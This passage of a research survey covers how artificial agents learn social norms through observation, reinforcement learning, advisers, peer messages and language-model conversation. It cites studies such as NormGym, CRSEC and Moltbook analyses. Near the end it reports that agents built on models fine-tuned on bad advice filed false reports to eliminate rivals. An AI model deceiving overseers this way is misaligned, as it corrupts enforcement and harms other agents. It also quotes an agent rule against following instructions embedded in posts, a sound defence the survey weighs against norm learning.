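| After 98% of violations | 2 | 3 |
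| After 25% of violations | 3 | 8 |
| None visible to the learner | 3 | 9 |

Fast adaptation is useful if the norm has lapsed, but if two offenders just went unnoticed, the learner will abandon a norm the group still holds.

Detecting a new norm takes much longer. Suppose the learner first watches 20 runs when no norm exists, ten of them through London, and nobody objects. If the learner assumes 99% compliance, these runs divide the odds of a ban by about 10³⁴. If the group then bans London, the learner needs about 114 compliant runs to return to its starting odds, and punished violations don't help. If it assumes 70% compliance, it needs 87 compliant runs or 14 punished violations.

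The delay arises because the formula gives old observations as much weight as new ones. A designer could reduce the weight of older observations by shrinking the logarithm of the odds by, say, 10% before each update. At 99% assumed compliance, the learner would then need only about 19 compliant runs to favour the new ban over no norm, however long the earlier period lasted. But the odds of an established norm could never exceed about 970, and a single unpunished violation would push them below 1. Cranefield and Dhiman leave incremental updating of the MCMC search to future work.

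Norms can also change when a group's members are replaced. Oldenburg and Tan simulated six agents, two in each of three roles, and replaced each agent at the end of its life with a newcomer that knew no norms. Three experienced agents knew the norms at the start. A prohibition against picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, although a single learner in the earlier experiment had picked up most of them within 300 steps.

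Newcomers had less opportunity to learn obligations than prohibitions, because everyone obeyed the prohibition but a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents' design probably made this worse. Every ten steps, each agent chose again which norms to follow, with a probability that matched its belief in them. An agent might therefore set off to clean the river and give up halfway, leaving observers with less evidence of the obligation.

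## How can an agent learn norms by trial and error?

An agent that learns by trial and error acts, receives a reward or a sanction, and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. Unlike a Bayesian learner, it does not need other agents to watch or a model of how they choose their actions. Most trial-and-error methods use reinforcement learning.

### Adjusting the value of an action

The agent keeps a number *Q*(*a*) for each action *a*, which estimates the reward that the action brings. After trying the action and receiving a reward *R*, it updates the estimate:

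*Q*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + γ(*R* − *Q*(*a*))

The *Q*(*a*) on the right is the old estimate and the one on the left is the new one. The learning rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. A sanction counts as a negative reward.

Savarimuthu uses this formula in the driving simulation mentioned earlier, with γ = 0.3. When two drivers meet, each receives 1 if they chose the same side of the road and −1 if they did not. Suppose a driver arrives from a country where everyone drives on the left, and values the left at 1. It has never tried the right, so that value is still 0. Everyone in the new country drives on the right, and the newcomer always picks the side with the higher value:

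| Meeting | Newcomer drives on | Reward | *Q*(left) | *Q*(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before arrival | | | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Left | −1 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Left | −1 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | −0.02 | 0.51 |

The newcomer switches to the right after two bad meetings. If it had tried the right so often at home that *Q*(right) had sunk to −1, it would never switch, because each bad meeting on the left would bring *Q*(left) closer to −1 but never below it. Most learners explore to avoid getting stuck like this. Under a common scheme called ε-greedy, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest value.

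Most norms also require the agent to keep separate values for the same action in different situations. In a restaurant, customers leave whether or not they have tipped, but the waiter shouts only at those who haven't. If the designer left the tip out of the agent's description of its situation, the agent would average the outcomes of leaving with and without tipping, and could not learn the tipping norm.

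### How fast a population settles on a convention

Researchers first used trial and error to study how conventions arise. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, give the example of factory robots that must all use the same one of two new attachment widgets. Either widget would work, but the designer could not specify one because neither existed when the robots were built. The robots therefore need a general rule for learning from their own results.

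After trying several such rules in 1992, Shoham and Tennenholtz concentrated on one called highest cumulative reward. Under this rule, an agent switches actions if another action has earned it more in total than its current one over the period it remembers. They proved that in the driving game, a population using this rule will almost certainly reach a convention eventually and never leave it.

One simulation measured how quickly agents settle on the same action. It had 100 agents, which started with random choices and met in random pairs. After 800 meetings, or 16 per agent on average, more than 85% of the agents had chosen the same action in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. This rose to 3,298 trials when agents erased their memories each time they changed their action. Forgetting helps because memories of old meetings become outdated as the population changes, but agents that remembered too little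 did not have enough evidence.

With a suitable memory, a population of *n* agents converged in fewer than 3*n* log *n* meetings. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no rule based only on an agent's own experience can do fundamentally better, because every agent that starts with the wrong action needs at least one meeting before it can change, and random pairing takes on the order of *n* log *n* meetings to reach every agent.

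The same rule was too slow for most practical purposes in a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by not cooperating. A norm that keeps agents from acting in their own interest is more like the dilemma than the driving game, so good results on conventions are weak evidence of how well trial and error works for norms that need enforcement.

Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, gave agents reinforcement learning algorithms and tested whether a population would still converge if each agent kept meeting different partners. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) describes their two games, in which agents learn which side of the road to drive on and who yields when two drivers reach an intersection together. According to Morris-Martin and colleagues, Sen and Airiau found that conventions with equal payoffs emerged equally often,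 and that convergence took longer when agents had more available actions.

The choice of algorithm can greatly affect how quickly agents converge on a norm. In a follow-up study, *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) placed 225 agents on a grid and had each play the driving game with a neighbour in every round. Agents using Q-learning, which is based on the kind of update shown above, converged in about 100 rounds. Agents using WoLF-PHC, which gradually adjusts the probability of each action, took about 1,000. Those using fictitious play, which responds to how often partners have chosen each action, took about 50,000. Agents with four neighbours converged faster than those with more, because they met the same neighbours more often.

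These speeds are hard to compare across papers. A round in the 2008 study includes a meeting for every agent, while an iteration in the 1997 study is a single meeting between two agents. The researchers also declare success at different points, such as when 85% or 95% of agents agree, or when the average payoff passes a threshold.

### Why a newcomer's problem is different

All these experiments study norm emergence, so they measure how fast a whole population settles on any convention. A newcomer to a settled population has an easier task in one respect, because the others have stopped changing. Under Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule, a newcomer with no history would switch after one bad meeting if it started on the wrong side.

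But a newcomer with a long history may find it harder to adapt. If it remembers 50 successful meetings on the left, it needs 51 bad ones before the total for the left falls below zero, compared with three if it remembers only its last five meetings. A short memory therefore helps a newcomer too, but it also makes the agent more likely to abandon a good habit after a few unusual meetings.

Mukherjee and colleagues came a little closer to the newcomer's situation by adding up to four agents that always drove on the same side. They expected learners near these agents to adopt that side and pass it on to their neighbours. To test a newcomer, however, a researcher would need to put one learner among 224 agents with a fixed habit.

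### Learning a taboo from punishment

An agent in a more complex world cannot keep a separate value for every possible situation. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the list of values with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned to similar situations. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021; final version 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this method to study how agents learn to obey and enforce a taboo.

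Eight agents at a time gather coloured berries, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps and then reduces the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to work out which berry caused the loss.

In some populations, eating the poisonous berry is also taboo. An agent that eats one appears to the others in a different colour but cannot see the change itself. Any agent that then hits it with a "punishing beam" gains 15 points, while the offender loses 35. A punisher loses 20 points for hitting an agent that has not broken a taboo.

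Only agents with a taboo learned to avoid the poison. They consistently stopped punishing innocent agents first, then became better at punishing offenders, and finally ate fewer taboo berries. An agent can learn to comply only once the others punish reliably, because otherwise many of its violations go unpunished.

In a third set of populations, the team added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule". These agents spent less time poisoned. Later in training, they even ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many colours were taboo. The researchers attribute this to the extra practice in punishing that the silly rule gave agents, since punishing is the same skill whichever berry the offender ate.

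The benefit to the group's total reward was smaller. After correcting for the number of tests, it was clear in only two of the ten periods of training, both in the middle. Punishing always takes more reward from the offender than it gives the punisher, and agents with the silly rule also gave up a harmless food.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not show how the taboos emerge, because they built in the taboos, the colour change and the reward for punishing. This is an advantage for studying norm discovery, since it gave the agents a fixed norm to find. The silly rule is especially relevant because an agent that learns from punishment discovers it in the same way as the important one. But the enforcers were also beginners, so the time the agents took is a poor guide to how fast a newcomer would learn among experienced punishers.

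### Language models that learn from repeated play

Agents driven by language models can learn by trial and error without changing their neural networks, if their prompts include a record of what happened to them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether such agents would settle on a convention.

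In the main experiment, 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs, and each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both received 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five meetings, including both choices and the points it earned.

Populations of all four models converged on a single letter. Three did so by round 15, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from 26 letters also converged.

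In tests with two letters, an agent running Llama 3.1 chose the same letter again 99.4% of the time after a successful first meeting. After a failure, it switched 97.3% of the time. A single failure therefore changed its behavior more than it changed that of the driver in the table.

The convention a group reached depended partly on the letters it could choose from. With Q and M, the agents had no significant preference in their first meeting, but by the third they chose M 56% of the time. They responded differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on the letter. These small differences accumulated until M became the usual convention. A designer therefore could not predict a group's convention by testing one agent's first choice.

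In the two-letter tests, an agent that had succeeded with Q and then met a partner choosing M picked M next 94% of the time. A newcomer that switches this readily should pick up an established convention quickly, but its partners may switch too. Members of a settled group remember more successes, so they should be less likely to switch, but the convention may still change.

Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding agents that always chose the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48 Llama 3 agents. In such a group, one newcomer that failed to learn the convention could overturn it.

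The NormGym benchmark is a more direct test because the norm is fixed and only the newcomer has to learn it. The models tested on it kept breaking norms after their early progress had slowed.

### A profitable strategy or a norm?

Savarimuthu objects that reinforcement learners cannot tell a norm from a profitable strategy. They do not expect others to behave the same way, and they cannot reason about why a norm exists or what would happen if they broke it.

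Suppose dropping litter in the park saves a visitor 1 point of effort and a punishment takes away 5 points. If punishers react to 25% of littering, the average reward for littering is 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.25, so an agent that learns slowly and keeps exploring will learn to use the bin. If they react to only 10%, the average reward is 0.5 and the agent will learn to litter. The group may disapprove of littering equally in both cases, but the agent learns only from the rewards it receives.

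The language models that played the naming game were told to maximise their own points and were never told that they belonged to a population. They still produced a convention that all of them followed, without any of them needing to know that it was a convention.

This objection is not serious for conventions. An agent that has learned to drive on the right because doing so is rewarded has learned what it needs to drive safely. The objection matters for norms that require agents to give something up, especially when the agents that punish violations leave. An agent that avoided littering only because of sanctions will start littering again once it discovers that the sanctions have stopped.

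People also follow norms partly out of self-interest. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats motivation as a matter of degree and suggests measuring it by how strongly compliance depends on external rewards. The reinforcement learner in the park is at one extreme of this scale because external reward is its only motive, while most people are probably somewhere in the middle.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children's early compliance and enforcement depend on general mental processes, not on a special capacity for norms. For example, people tend to like familiar behaviour and dislike unexpected behaviour, and this alone may make them friendlier to those who conform. If Heyes is right, an agent could help enforce norms without having any concept of them, as Köster's agents did.

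*Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* questions how far this argument would extend. Female fruit flies that see others choose males of a certain colour come to prefer that colour themselves, and the preference spreads through the population. If learned conformity were enough for a norm, fruit flies would have norms. Requiring enforcement as well would exclude the flies but not Köster's agents, which punished offenders because the game rewarded them for it. The dispute is partly about how to define a norm. In practice, a newcomer needs to predict what others will object to, and it cannot do that from a list of the rewards for its own actions.

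Designers can give the agent a separate representation of the norm so that it does not rely entirely on its own payoffs. In *Punish and Voice* (2013), simulated agents decide whether to contribute to a common good based on both self-interest and the salience of a norm, meaning how important the norm currently seems to them. Its salience changes with the behaviour they observe.

### Extracting a rule from learned behaviour

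Morris-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff-maximising agent may follow a norm without recognising it. They propose monitoring agents' behaviour and encoding the patterns that emerge as explicit norms. A traffic system could then tell newcomers to drive on the right, even if none of its drivers had learned this as a rule.

Köster and colleagues show how a designer might examine a single agent. They placed trained agents alone in a room containing only one berry and measured how long they took to eat it. Agents trained with taboos against pink and green berries avoided both, although they had never been in such a room. From this, a designer could write the rule "do not eat pink or green berries".

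That rule describes what the agent avoids but not why. The agent might have learned to avoid the pink berry because of the poison or because of the punishment. The researchers could tell which because they also trained agents without a taboo, and those agents did not avoid the berry. A newcomer usually has no such comparison. It may know that a road brings low rewards, but not whether this is because other drivers disapprove or because the road has potholes.

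### Norms that trial and error misses

A newcomer cannot try every action, so it learns only the norms that its own behaviour triggers. Many norms also depend on circumstances or the order of events, so there are far more possible trials than actions.

This gap often does no harm. A customer who never takes photographs does not need to know whether the restaurant bans them. The gap becomes a problem when the agent gets a new goal or the circumstances change. An agent may work in a building for years without learning what it must do when the fire alarm sounds, and its first chance to learn may be a real fire.

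When a reinforcement learner breaks a norm and nobody reacts, it wrongly infers that the action is permitted. Each time it litters unpunished, for example, it raises its estimate of how rewarding littering is. Morris-Martin and colleagues warn against inferring permission from a lack of punishment, since a group may hold a norm without enforcing it.

Late feedback causes similar difficulties. Köster's agents never learned by themselves to avoid the poison, although it later reduced their rewards every time. A late speeding fine would be even harder to connect with the offence, unless it came with a reason the agent could read.

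Trial and error can also produce false prohibitions. Suppose sitting on the grass is allowed, but a bad-tempered visitor shouts at an agent the first time it sits there. With a punishment of −5 and a learning rate of 0.3, the value of sitting falls from 0 to −1.5. If the value of walking on is 0, an agent that always chooses the option with the higher value will never sit on the grass again, so it will never discover its mistake. For the same reason, the agent will not notice when a group drops a norm it used to enforce.

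Exploration would eventually correct such mistakes, but it also makes agents break conventions they have already learned. The Q-learners in the 2008 driving study picked a side at random 10% of the time. Half of those choices would be wrong, so even after the whole population had settled on a convention, each agent would continue to break it on about 5% of its drives.

### Ways to break fewer norms while learning

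One solution is to explore less over time. An agent might try many things in its first days, when others may forgive a newcomer, and then mostly repeat what has worked. It should still explore occasionally if norms may change, preferably where a mistake would do little damage.

Savarimuthu suggests that an agent learn from sanctions for accidental violations. If it receives a sanction for dropping litter, for example, it can treat a rule against littering as a candidate norm and check in later interactions whether littering brings sanctions. This avoids deliberate violations, but the agent remains unaware of any norm it has not yet broken by chance.

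Exploring in a simulation is safer, as in the framework from *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules*, where a person judges selected cases. The choice of cases matters because human judgements are expensive. Take the customer who can pay or not, tip or not, and take a photograph or not. If the three choices do not affect one another, four judgements can settle all eight combinations:

| Simulated behaviour | Judgement | What the agent learns |
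|---|---|---|
| Pay, tip, no photograph | Acceptable | A starting point |
| Tip only | Unacceptable | Payment is required |
| Pay only | Unacceptable | A tip is required |
| Pay, tip, photograph | Acceptable | Photographs are allowed |

The agent learns both obligations without leaving a real waiter unpaid. However, all the information about the norms comes from the person. The simulation can show what the customer might do, but its waiters will object to a missing tip only if somebody has programmed the tipping norm into them.

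If the designer already knows some of the norms, a program can enforce them during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a "normative supervisor" that uses a theorem prover to check each action against a set of norms. An earlier version restricted the agent's choices, but this one only punishes violations. The agent learns to pursue its original goal and comply with the norms as separate objectives. In a version of Pac-Man, the punishments worked regardless of their size. The supervisor cannot discover norms, but it could save a newcomer from having to learn the published rules by breaking them.

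A designer can also give the agent some knowledge of common norms before it arrives. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a "normative prior", a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, for instance from children's stories. The model steers reinforcement learning towards acceptable actions, so an agent trained this way might never try littering. But even ten-year-old stories may teach the agent norms that people have since abandoned, and the agent cannot work out an arbitrary local rule, such as a taboo on green berries, from general knowledge.

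## How can an agent learn norms by asking or being told?

A restaurant customer who asks whether to tip can learn in one exchange what trial and error would teach only after a scene with the waiter. In the NormGym benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol complied far more often when the experimenters told it the hidden norm. Li and colleagues also break its joint success rate down by type of norm:

| What the norm governs | Joint success when the model had to infer it | Joint success when told |
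|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go | 69.4% | 100% |
| How or when an agent may move | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| How agents queue | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Who may use shared seats or doors | 48.5% | 84.8% |

Being told helped most with queues, perhaps because a queue's shape is easy to describe but hard to infer from scattered sightings. However, the experimenters' information was always true and complete, whereas a newcomer to an open system has to rely on other agents, who may be mistaken, forgetful or dishonest.

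### Advisers and role models

The earliest designs gave the whole society one adviser. In Boman's design (1999), as Savarimuthu describes it, agents consult this adviser before they choose an action. In Verhagen's (2001), the adviser, who may be the group's leader, comments on choices that agents have already made.

An agent that asks first can avoid a violation, but only if it knows what to ask about. A visitor who has never heard of tipping, for example, will not ask about it. An adviser who comments afterwards can raise the subject, but by then the visitor has left without tipping. The visitor could instead describe their plan in advance (order, eat, pay and leave) and let the adviser point out what is missing.

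Savarimuthu considers a central adviser suitable for closed societies but doubts that it would work in open, changing ones. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2007) therefore let agents request advice from any of several role models, which spreads the work of passing on and monitoring norms across many agents. But a role model may describe its own principles rather than the group's, and an agent that consults only one role model cannot tell the difference.

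Savarimuthu reports no figures on how accurately agents learned from any of these advisers. Two years later, *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* still found only a few simulation studies that used communication.

### Collecting evidence from peers

The EMIL architecture needs no recognised authority. Its designers treat a norm as a behaviour that spreads because agents prescribe it to one another and come to believe the prescription. An EMIL agent therefore looks for norms in the messages its peers exchange.

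These messages come in five types. One type, deontics, divides situations into acceptable and unacceptable, as in "smoking in here is unacceptable". Another conveys evaluations, such as a remark that somebody behaved badly. The agent stores the messages and uses them to update its "normative board", which holds normative beliefs about what the norms are and normative goals that guide what the agent tries to do. An agent can therefore know about a norm without having decided to follow it. It can also filter other agents' requests before they influence its decisions, and tell others about the norms it has recognised.

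Savarimuthu's account does not specify how much evidence an EMIL agent needs before it accepts a belief, but any threshold involves a trade-off. If one message is enough, a single agent can create a false belief by stating a private rule as though everyone shared it. Requiring three different speakers prevents this, but if a real norm comes up in only one conversation in ten, a newcomer will need about 30 conversations to accept it.

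Andrighetto and colleagues (2010) compared these "norm recognisers" with agents that imitated others. The recognisers identified a pool of potential norms, while the imitators produced only one. This shows that recognisers can consider several norms at once, but not how accurately they identify them. Savarimuthu reports the result as better performance, but a larger pool is an advantage only if the norms are real. The sanction-mining agents in the park also found several candidates, including a ban on eating that nobody held. Savarimuthu adds that the EMIL project seems to lack concrete examples of norms that coexist or conflict.

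### Can warnings replace punishments?

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, tested whether communication can do some of the work of punishment. They simulated a pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents move between their homes, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic, with goals such as shopping or hiking. From the beginning, one norm forbids agents with symptoms to be in public places. Other agents can react to a violation in three main ways:

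- A **sanction** forces the offender to quarantine at home.
- A **tell** explicitly states what the offender did and what punishment may follow.
- A **hint** shows disapproval indirectly, for example through coldness, and leaves the offender to work out the reason.

The agents use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. Tells and hints change what they learn by adding a "shaping reward" *F* to the ordinary reward:

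*F* = γΦ(*s*′, *a*′)κ − Φ(*s*, *a*)

Here Φ is the value the agent attaches to an action *a* in a situation *s* because of the message, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action. γ discounts future rewards, and κ is the probability that the sanction will follow, which the researchers set to 0.5 for tells and 0.3 for hints. A warning can therefore make the café less attractive to an infected agent before anyone has punished it for going there, although the agent does not store the norm as a rule.

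The researchers compared five societies. In four of them, agents received some kind of reaction with the same total probability of 38%, so that no society had more information to learn from. The results, averaged over 20 runs, were:

| Society | Reactions | Infected agents at home | Vaccinated | Deceased | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | None | 61% | 82% | 41% | 0.19 |
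| Penalty | 38% sanctions | 96% | 37% | 20% | 0.26 |
| Tell | 20% sanctions, 18% tells | 95% | 35% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Emote | 20% sanctions, 18% expressed emotions | 95% | 33% | 29% | 0.23 |
| Nest | 20% sanctions, 18% hints | 99% | 94% | 2% | 0.31 |

When tells replaced almost half of the sanctions, infected agents stayed at home about as often and agents satisfied their goals equally well. This is encouraging for newcomers, because a warning does the offender much less harm than a forced quarantine. But the result doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that direct messages, as well as hints, make norms emerge faster. Nest and Emote were the societies that passed the researchers' threshold of 90% compliance sooner.

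The success of hints is also hard to interpret. A tell only signalled a possible sanction, while a hint in Nest also had an immediate emotional effect. Nest may therefore have done better because its messages had two effects, not because they were subtle. The difference in deaths is an even less reliable measure of norm learning, because far more agents in Nest got vaccinated, and the original norm did not require vaccination.

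Tzeng and colleagues assumed that all messages were honest and that agents could interpret them. The agents also shared what they learned through a common policy, so the simulation did not test whether a newcomer could learn from experienced members.

### How language-model agents pass on norms

Agents driven by language models can exchange norms in ordinary sentences. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, designed an architecture called CRSEC for this purpose. A few agents, the "norm entrepreneurs", start with personal norms that they want others to adopt. A norm then passes from one agent to another in four steps:

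1. The sender notices behaviour that conflicts with its own norms and decides whether to say something. Entrepreneurs always do, while an introverted ordinary agent may keep quiet.
2. The receiver reviews the conversation and writes down any norm it finds. It scores the norm's importance from 1 to 100 and labels it as descriptive (what people usually do) or injunctive (what they ought to do).
3. The receiver checks that the norm matches the conversation, is not a duplicate, has the right label and does not conflict with any norm it already holds.
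4. If the norm passes all four checks, the receiver adopts it as a personal norm and considers it when planning and acting.

Agents can also extract norms from their thoughts about what they observe, and they apply the same checks.

The team tested CRSEC in the café of Smallville, a simulated town, with three entrepreneurs and seven ordinary agents. The agents had conflicting preferences about smoking, noise and tipping. In all five runs, every agent had adopted and was following norms against indoor smoking and noise by the end of the second simulated day. A tipping norm also emerged each time, but more slowly. Half the agents had favoured tipping at the start, including two of the three entrepreneurs. Each run cost more than $500 and took about a week.

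One of the agents, Carlos, was a habitual smoker. At 9:00 on the first day, an agent called Tamara told him that smoking indoors was harmful. He apologised and put out his cigarette, but lit another 12 minutes later. An entrepreneur called Abigail then told him that the café strictly prohibited smoking, and by 9:17 he had adopted the norm. The next day he reminded another smoker of it.

When Abigail spoke to Carlos, only a few agents held the smoking ban as a personal norm, and others in the café favoured smoking. Her statement became true partly because agents like Carlos believed it. An entrepreneur creates a norm this way, but in an established group the same process could mislead a newcomer, because none of the four checks tests whether anyone else holds the norm.

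The check for conflicts could also make a newcomer reject a true report. A newcomer that already has a personal norm against tipping may discard the information that customers here must tip. CRSEC combines learning what a group expects with deciding whether to agree, while EMIL keeps these steps separate.

Thirty people rated how well the agents carried out the steps, on a scale from 1 to 7. Finding norms in conversations scored 5.77, but the immediate checks scored 5.14. The raters noticed that agents gave most norms an importance between 80 and 100, so the agents could hardly distinguish a minor rule from a serious one.

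Language models also learn in training that people object to indoor smoking, so the experiment does not show that they can pick up an unfamiliar norm from a conversation. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers limit what they can discover when they design how norms spread or build human normative capacities into agents. It cites Ren and colleagues' use of explicit norms as an example of building in such capacities. The Smallville results show that agents with these modules can spread norms, but not that language models would do so without them.

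Newcomers may also have to learn what to do when someone else breaks a norm. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents formed metanorms purely through dialogue. Metanorms are norms about enforcement, such as an expectation that members will punish anyone who lets offenders off.

### Refusals that give no reason

A newcomer cannot always learn from conversation which norm it has broken. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that people often sanction one another through silence, avoidance or exclusion. In their experiment, a newcomer answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with other language-model agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they reply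 "No response."

A newcomer with only a memory of earlier discussions usually failed to learn the norm. It did much better with a separate module that edited its messages to fit what the group seemed to expect, although the results varied with the norm and the module's underlying model.

The modules also copied meaningless habits that the group did not enforce, even when the researchers penalised the newcomer for copying them. In one case the norm required only one symbol, but the module inferred that messages also needed a second symbol and two particular words.

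In NormGym, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook a shared habit for the norm, possibly because NormGym marks an offender as soon as it breaks the norm, while a refusal in the discussion experiment applies to a whole message. If the newcomer could ask which part was wrong, one honest answer might be enough to identify the norm. Wynn and colleagues excluded such answers because stating the norm would turn the task into following instructions.

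### Correction in a deployed community

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets researchers observe whether agents correct one another outside an experiment. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They found that posts containing instructions were more likely than others to attract replies urging caution, which they interpret as norm enforcement.

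This is weak evidence because the study classified text by keywords. A post counted as instructional if it contained even one word such as "use" or "should", and a reply counted as enforcement if it contained a word such as "risky". The study also could not establish whether any agent changed its behaviour as a result.

In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined what happened after an agent was challenged, comparing five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar topics. They defined a challenge as a reply that questioned an earlier comment's accuracy, evidence, meaning or appropriateness.

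| After a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone replies | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| The author returns and makes a substantive correction in a continuing exchange | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The program that detected challenges made more mistakes on Moltbook than on Reddit. Correcting for this narrowed but did not close the relative gap in replies. Many challenges also concerned facts rather than norms, so these figures do not directly measure norm learning. Still, a newcomer reading Moltbook would find many statements about how to behave but very little evidence of whether anyone follows them.

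The agents may not have seen the criticism. Zhang and colleagues gave four language models the same kinds of challenge under different conditions. GPT-5.4 responded with words of clarification or correction in 40.9% of cases when it could see the challenge, but in only 7.8% when it could not. Notifying the models that they had a reply helped less than showing them the challenge, and slightly reduced corrections in one model. A platform that wants members to teach newcomers its norms therefore has to show newcomers the text of members' objections.

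An agent's own instructions can also prevent it from learning norms. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the operating rules for a cautious Moltbook agent, which must not "follow instructions embedded in other agents' posts". This rule is a sensible protection against manipulation, but it also covers a post telling newcomers to introduce themselves before joining a discussion. The agent could record such a post as a claim about the group's norms and look for confirmation before acting on it. To do this, it would need EMIL's distinction between believing that a norm exists and deciding to comply with it.

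### Informants who lie or leave things out

Whether an informant lies may depend on what it stands to gain. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that competed as advertisers, chatbots or fishing businesses and could report one another for breaking norms. Some agents ran on models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. As advertisers or chatbots, these agents often filed false reports to get rid of rivals, although nobody had trained them to. As fishing businesses, they reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others threatened their own catch.

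A newcomer should consider how the informant would benefit from each answer. Suppose the newcomer asks whether a restaurant requires tips, and honest informants are right 90% of the time. If all informants are honest, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a tipping norm by nine, and a "no" divides them by nine.

Now suppose one informant in five is a waiter who always says yes, and the newcomer cannot tell which informants are waiters. The probability of hearing "yes" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 if there is a norm, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if there is not. A "yes" now multiplies the odds of a norm by only about 3.3, while a "no" still divides them by nine, because only honest informants say it. If the newcomer knows it is talking to a waiter, a "yes" does not change the odds.

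Asking several agents helps if their answers are independent. Three honest informants who each say yes would multiply the odds by 9³, or 729. But if all three are repeating what the same customer told them, the newcomer learns little more than it would from one of them.

Ye and Steinhardt found that enforcement resisted abuse better when it tracked each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. A newcomer has no record of other agents' reliability, but it could start one by asking them about norms it already knows.

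Honest informants can also give incomplete answers. Wynn and colleagues note that groups often do not state their norms in full. When asked about a restaurant's norms, a regular customer may mention tipping but forget that one table is always kept for the owner's family. Knowing the norms of other restaurants will not help a newcomer guess such a local rule.

The norms informants describe may also differ from those the group enforces. A newcomer can learn more about enforcement by asking what happened the last time somebody left without tipping, much as agents in Savarimuthu's driving simulation ask about one another's rewards. The newcomer may learn that nobody objects when someone breaks the official rule, but the answer describes only one case.

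### Does natural language remove the need for a protocol?

Traditional multi-agent systems communicate norms in a formal language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives the example O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, which obliges agent A to pay a fee if it enters the park. A program can process this rule directly, but only if it uses the same symbols. An agent whose developers used the name "admission_charge" would not recognise "pay_fee". A fixed vocabulary also cannot express a norm that its designers did not anticipate.

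Alcaraz and colleagues believe that language models could make communicative methods much simpler, because agents from different developers could discuss norms without a standardised language. This is plausible for vocabulary, since a language model can easily recognise that a fee and an admission charge may be the same thing. However, their roadmap for the field calls for simple, extensible protocols for sharing norms.

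An agent that is told a norm in natural language still faces much of the difficulty of interpreting it. "We tip here" could describe a habit or a duty, and "we" could mean the regulars or everyone. It is also unclear whether the norm applies when the bill includes a service charge. Ren and colleagues added their checks partly because language models sometimes mislabeled norms or recorded norms that did not match the conversation.

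The NormGym results suggest that telling an agent a norm accurately and explicitly may not be enough to ensure compliance. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol always succeeded if it concerned where agents could go, but failed in about 15% of episodes if it concerned how agents moved or who could use shared resources. Its success rate on queueing norms fell from 91.7% on familiar layouts to 83.4% on new ones. A conventional planning program with the norm built in succeeded every time, so compliance was possible. The scores do not show whether the model misunderstood the norm or failed to apply it.

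A protocol can also prompt the informant for details it might leave out. The messages used by Tzeng and colleagues have separate fields for the sender, the receiver, the condition and the consequence. Language-model agents could keep this structure but fill in the fields in ordinary language:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the information | A regular customer who has seen two people rebuked |
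| Who must comply | Customers who eat at a table |
| What they must do | Leave a tip before departing |
| Exceptions | The bill includes a service charge |
| What follows a breach | The waiter complains |

Agents would still have to agree on the fields, but this is easier than agreeing on a symbol for every possible action. The form would also make it clearer whether an informant is reporting a group norm or a personal one, although the informant could still lie.

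Researchers could test this by adapting Wynn and colleagues' experiment. After each refusal, the newcomer would ask one question, and the group would reply in free text in some runs and with the form in others. The difference in later refusals would show how much the form helps.

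## What does each family cost in broken norms, data and computation?

Alcaraz and colleagues call observatory methods safe, experiential methods efficient and communicative methods complex. Safety here refers to broken norms, efficiency to evidence or running time, and complexity to the work of building the agent, so a method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

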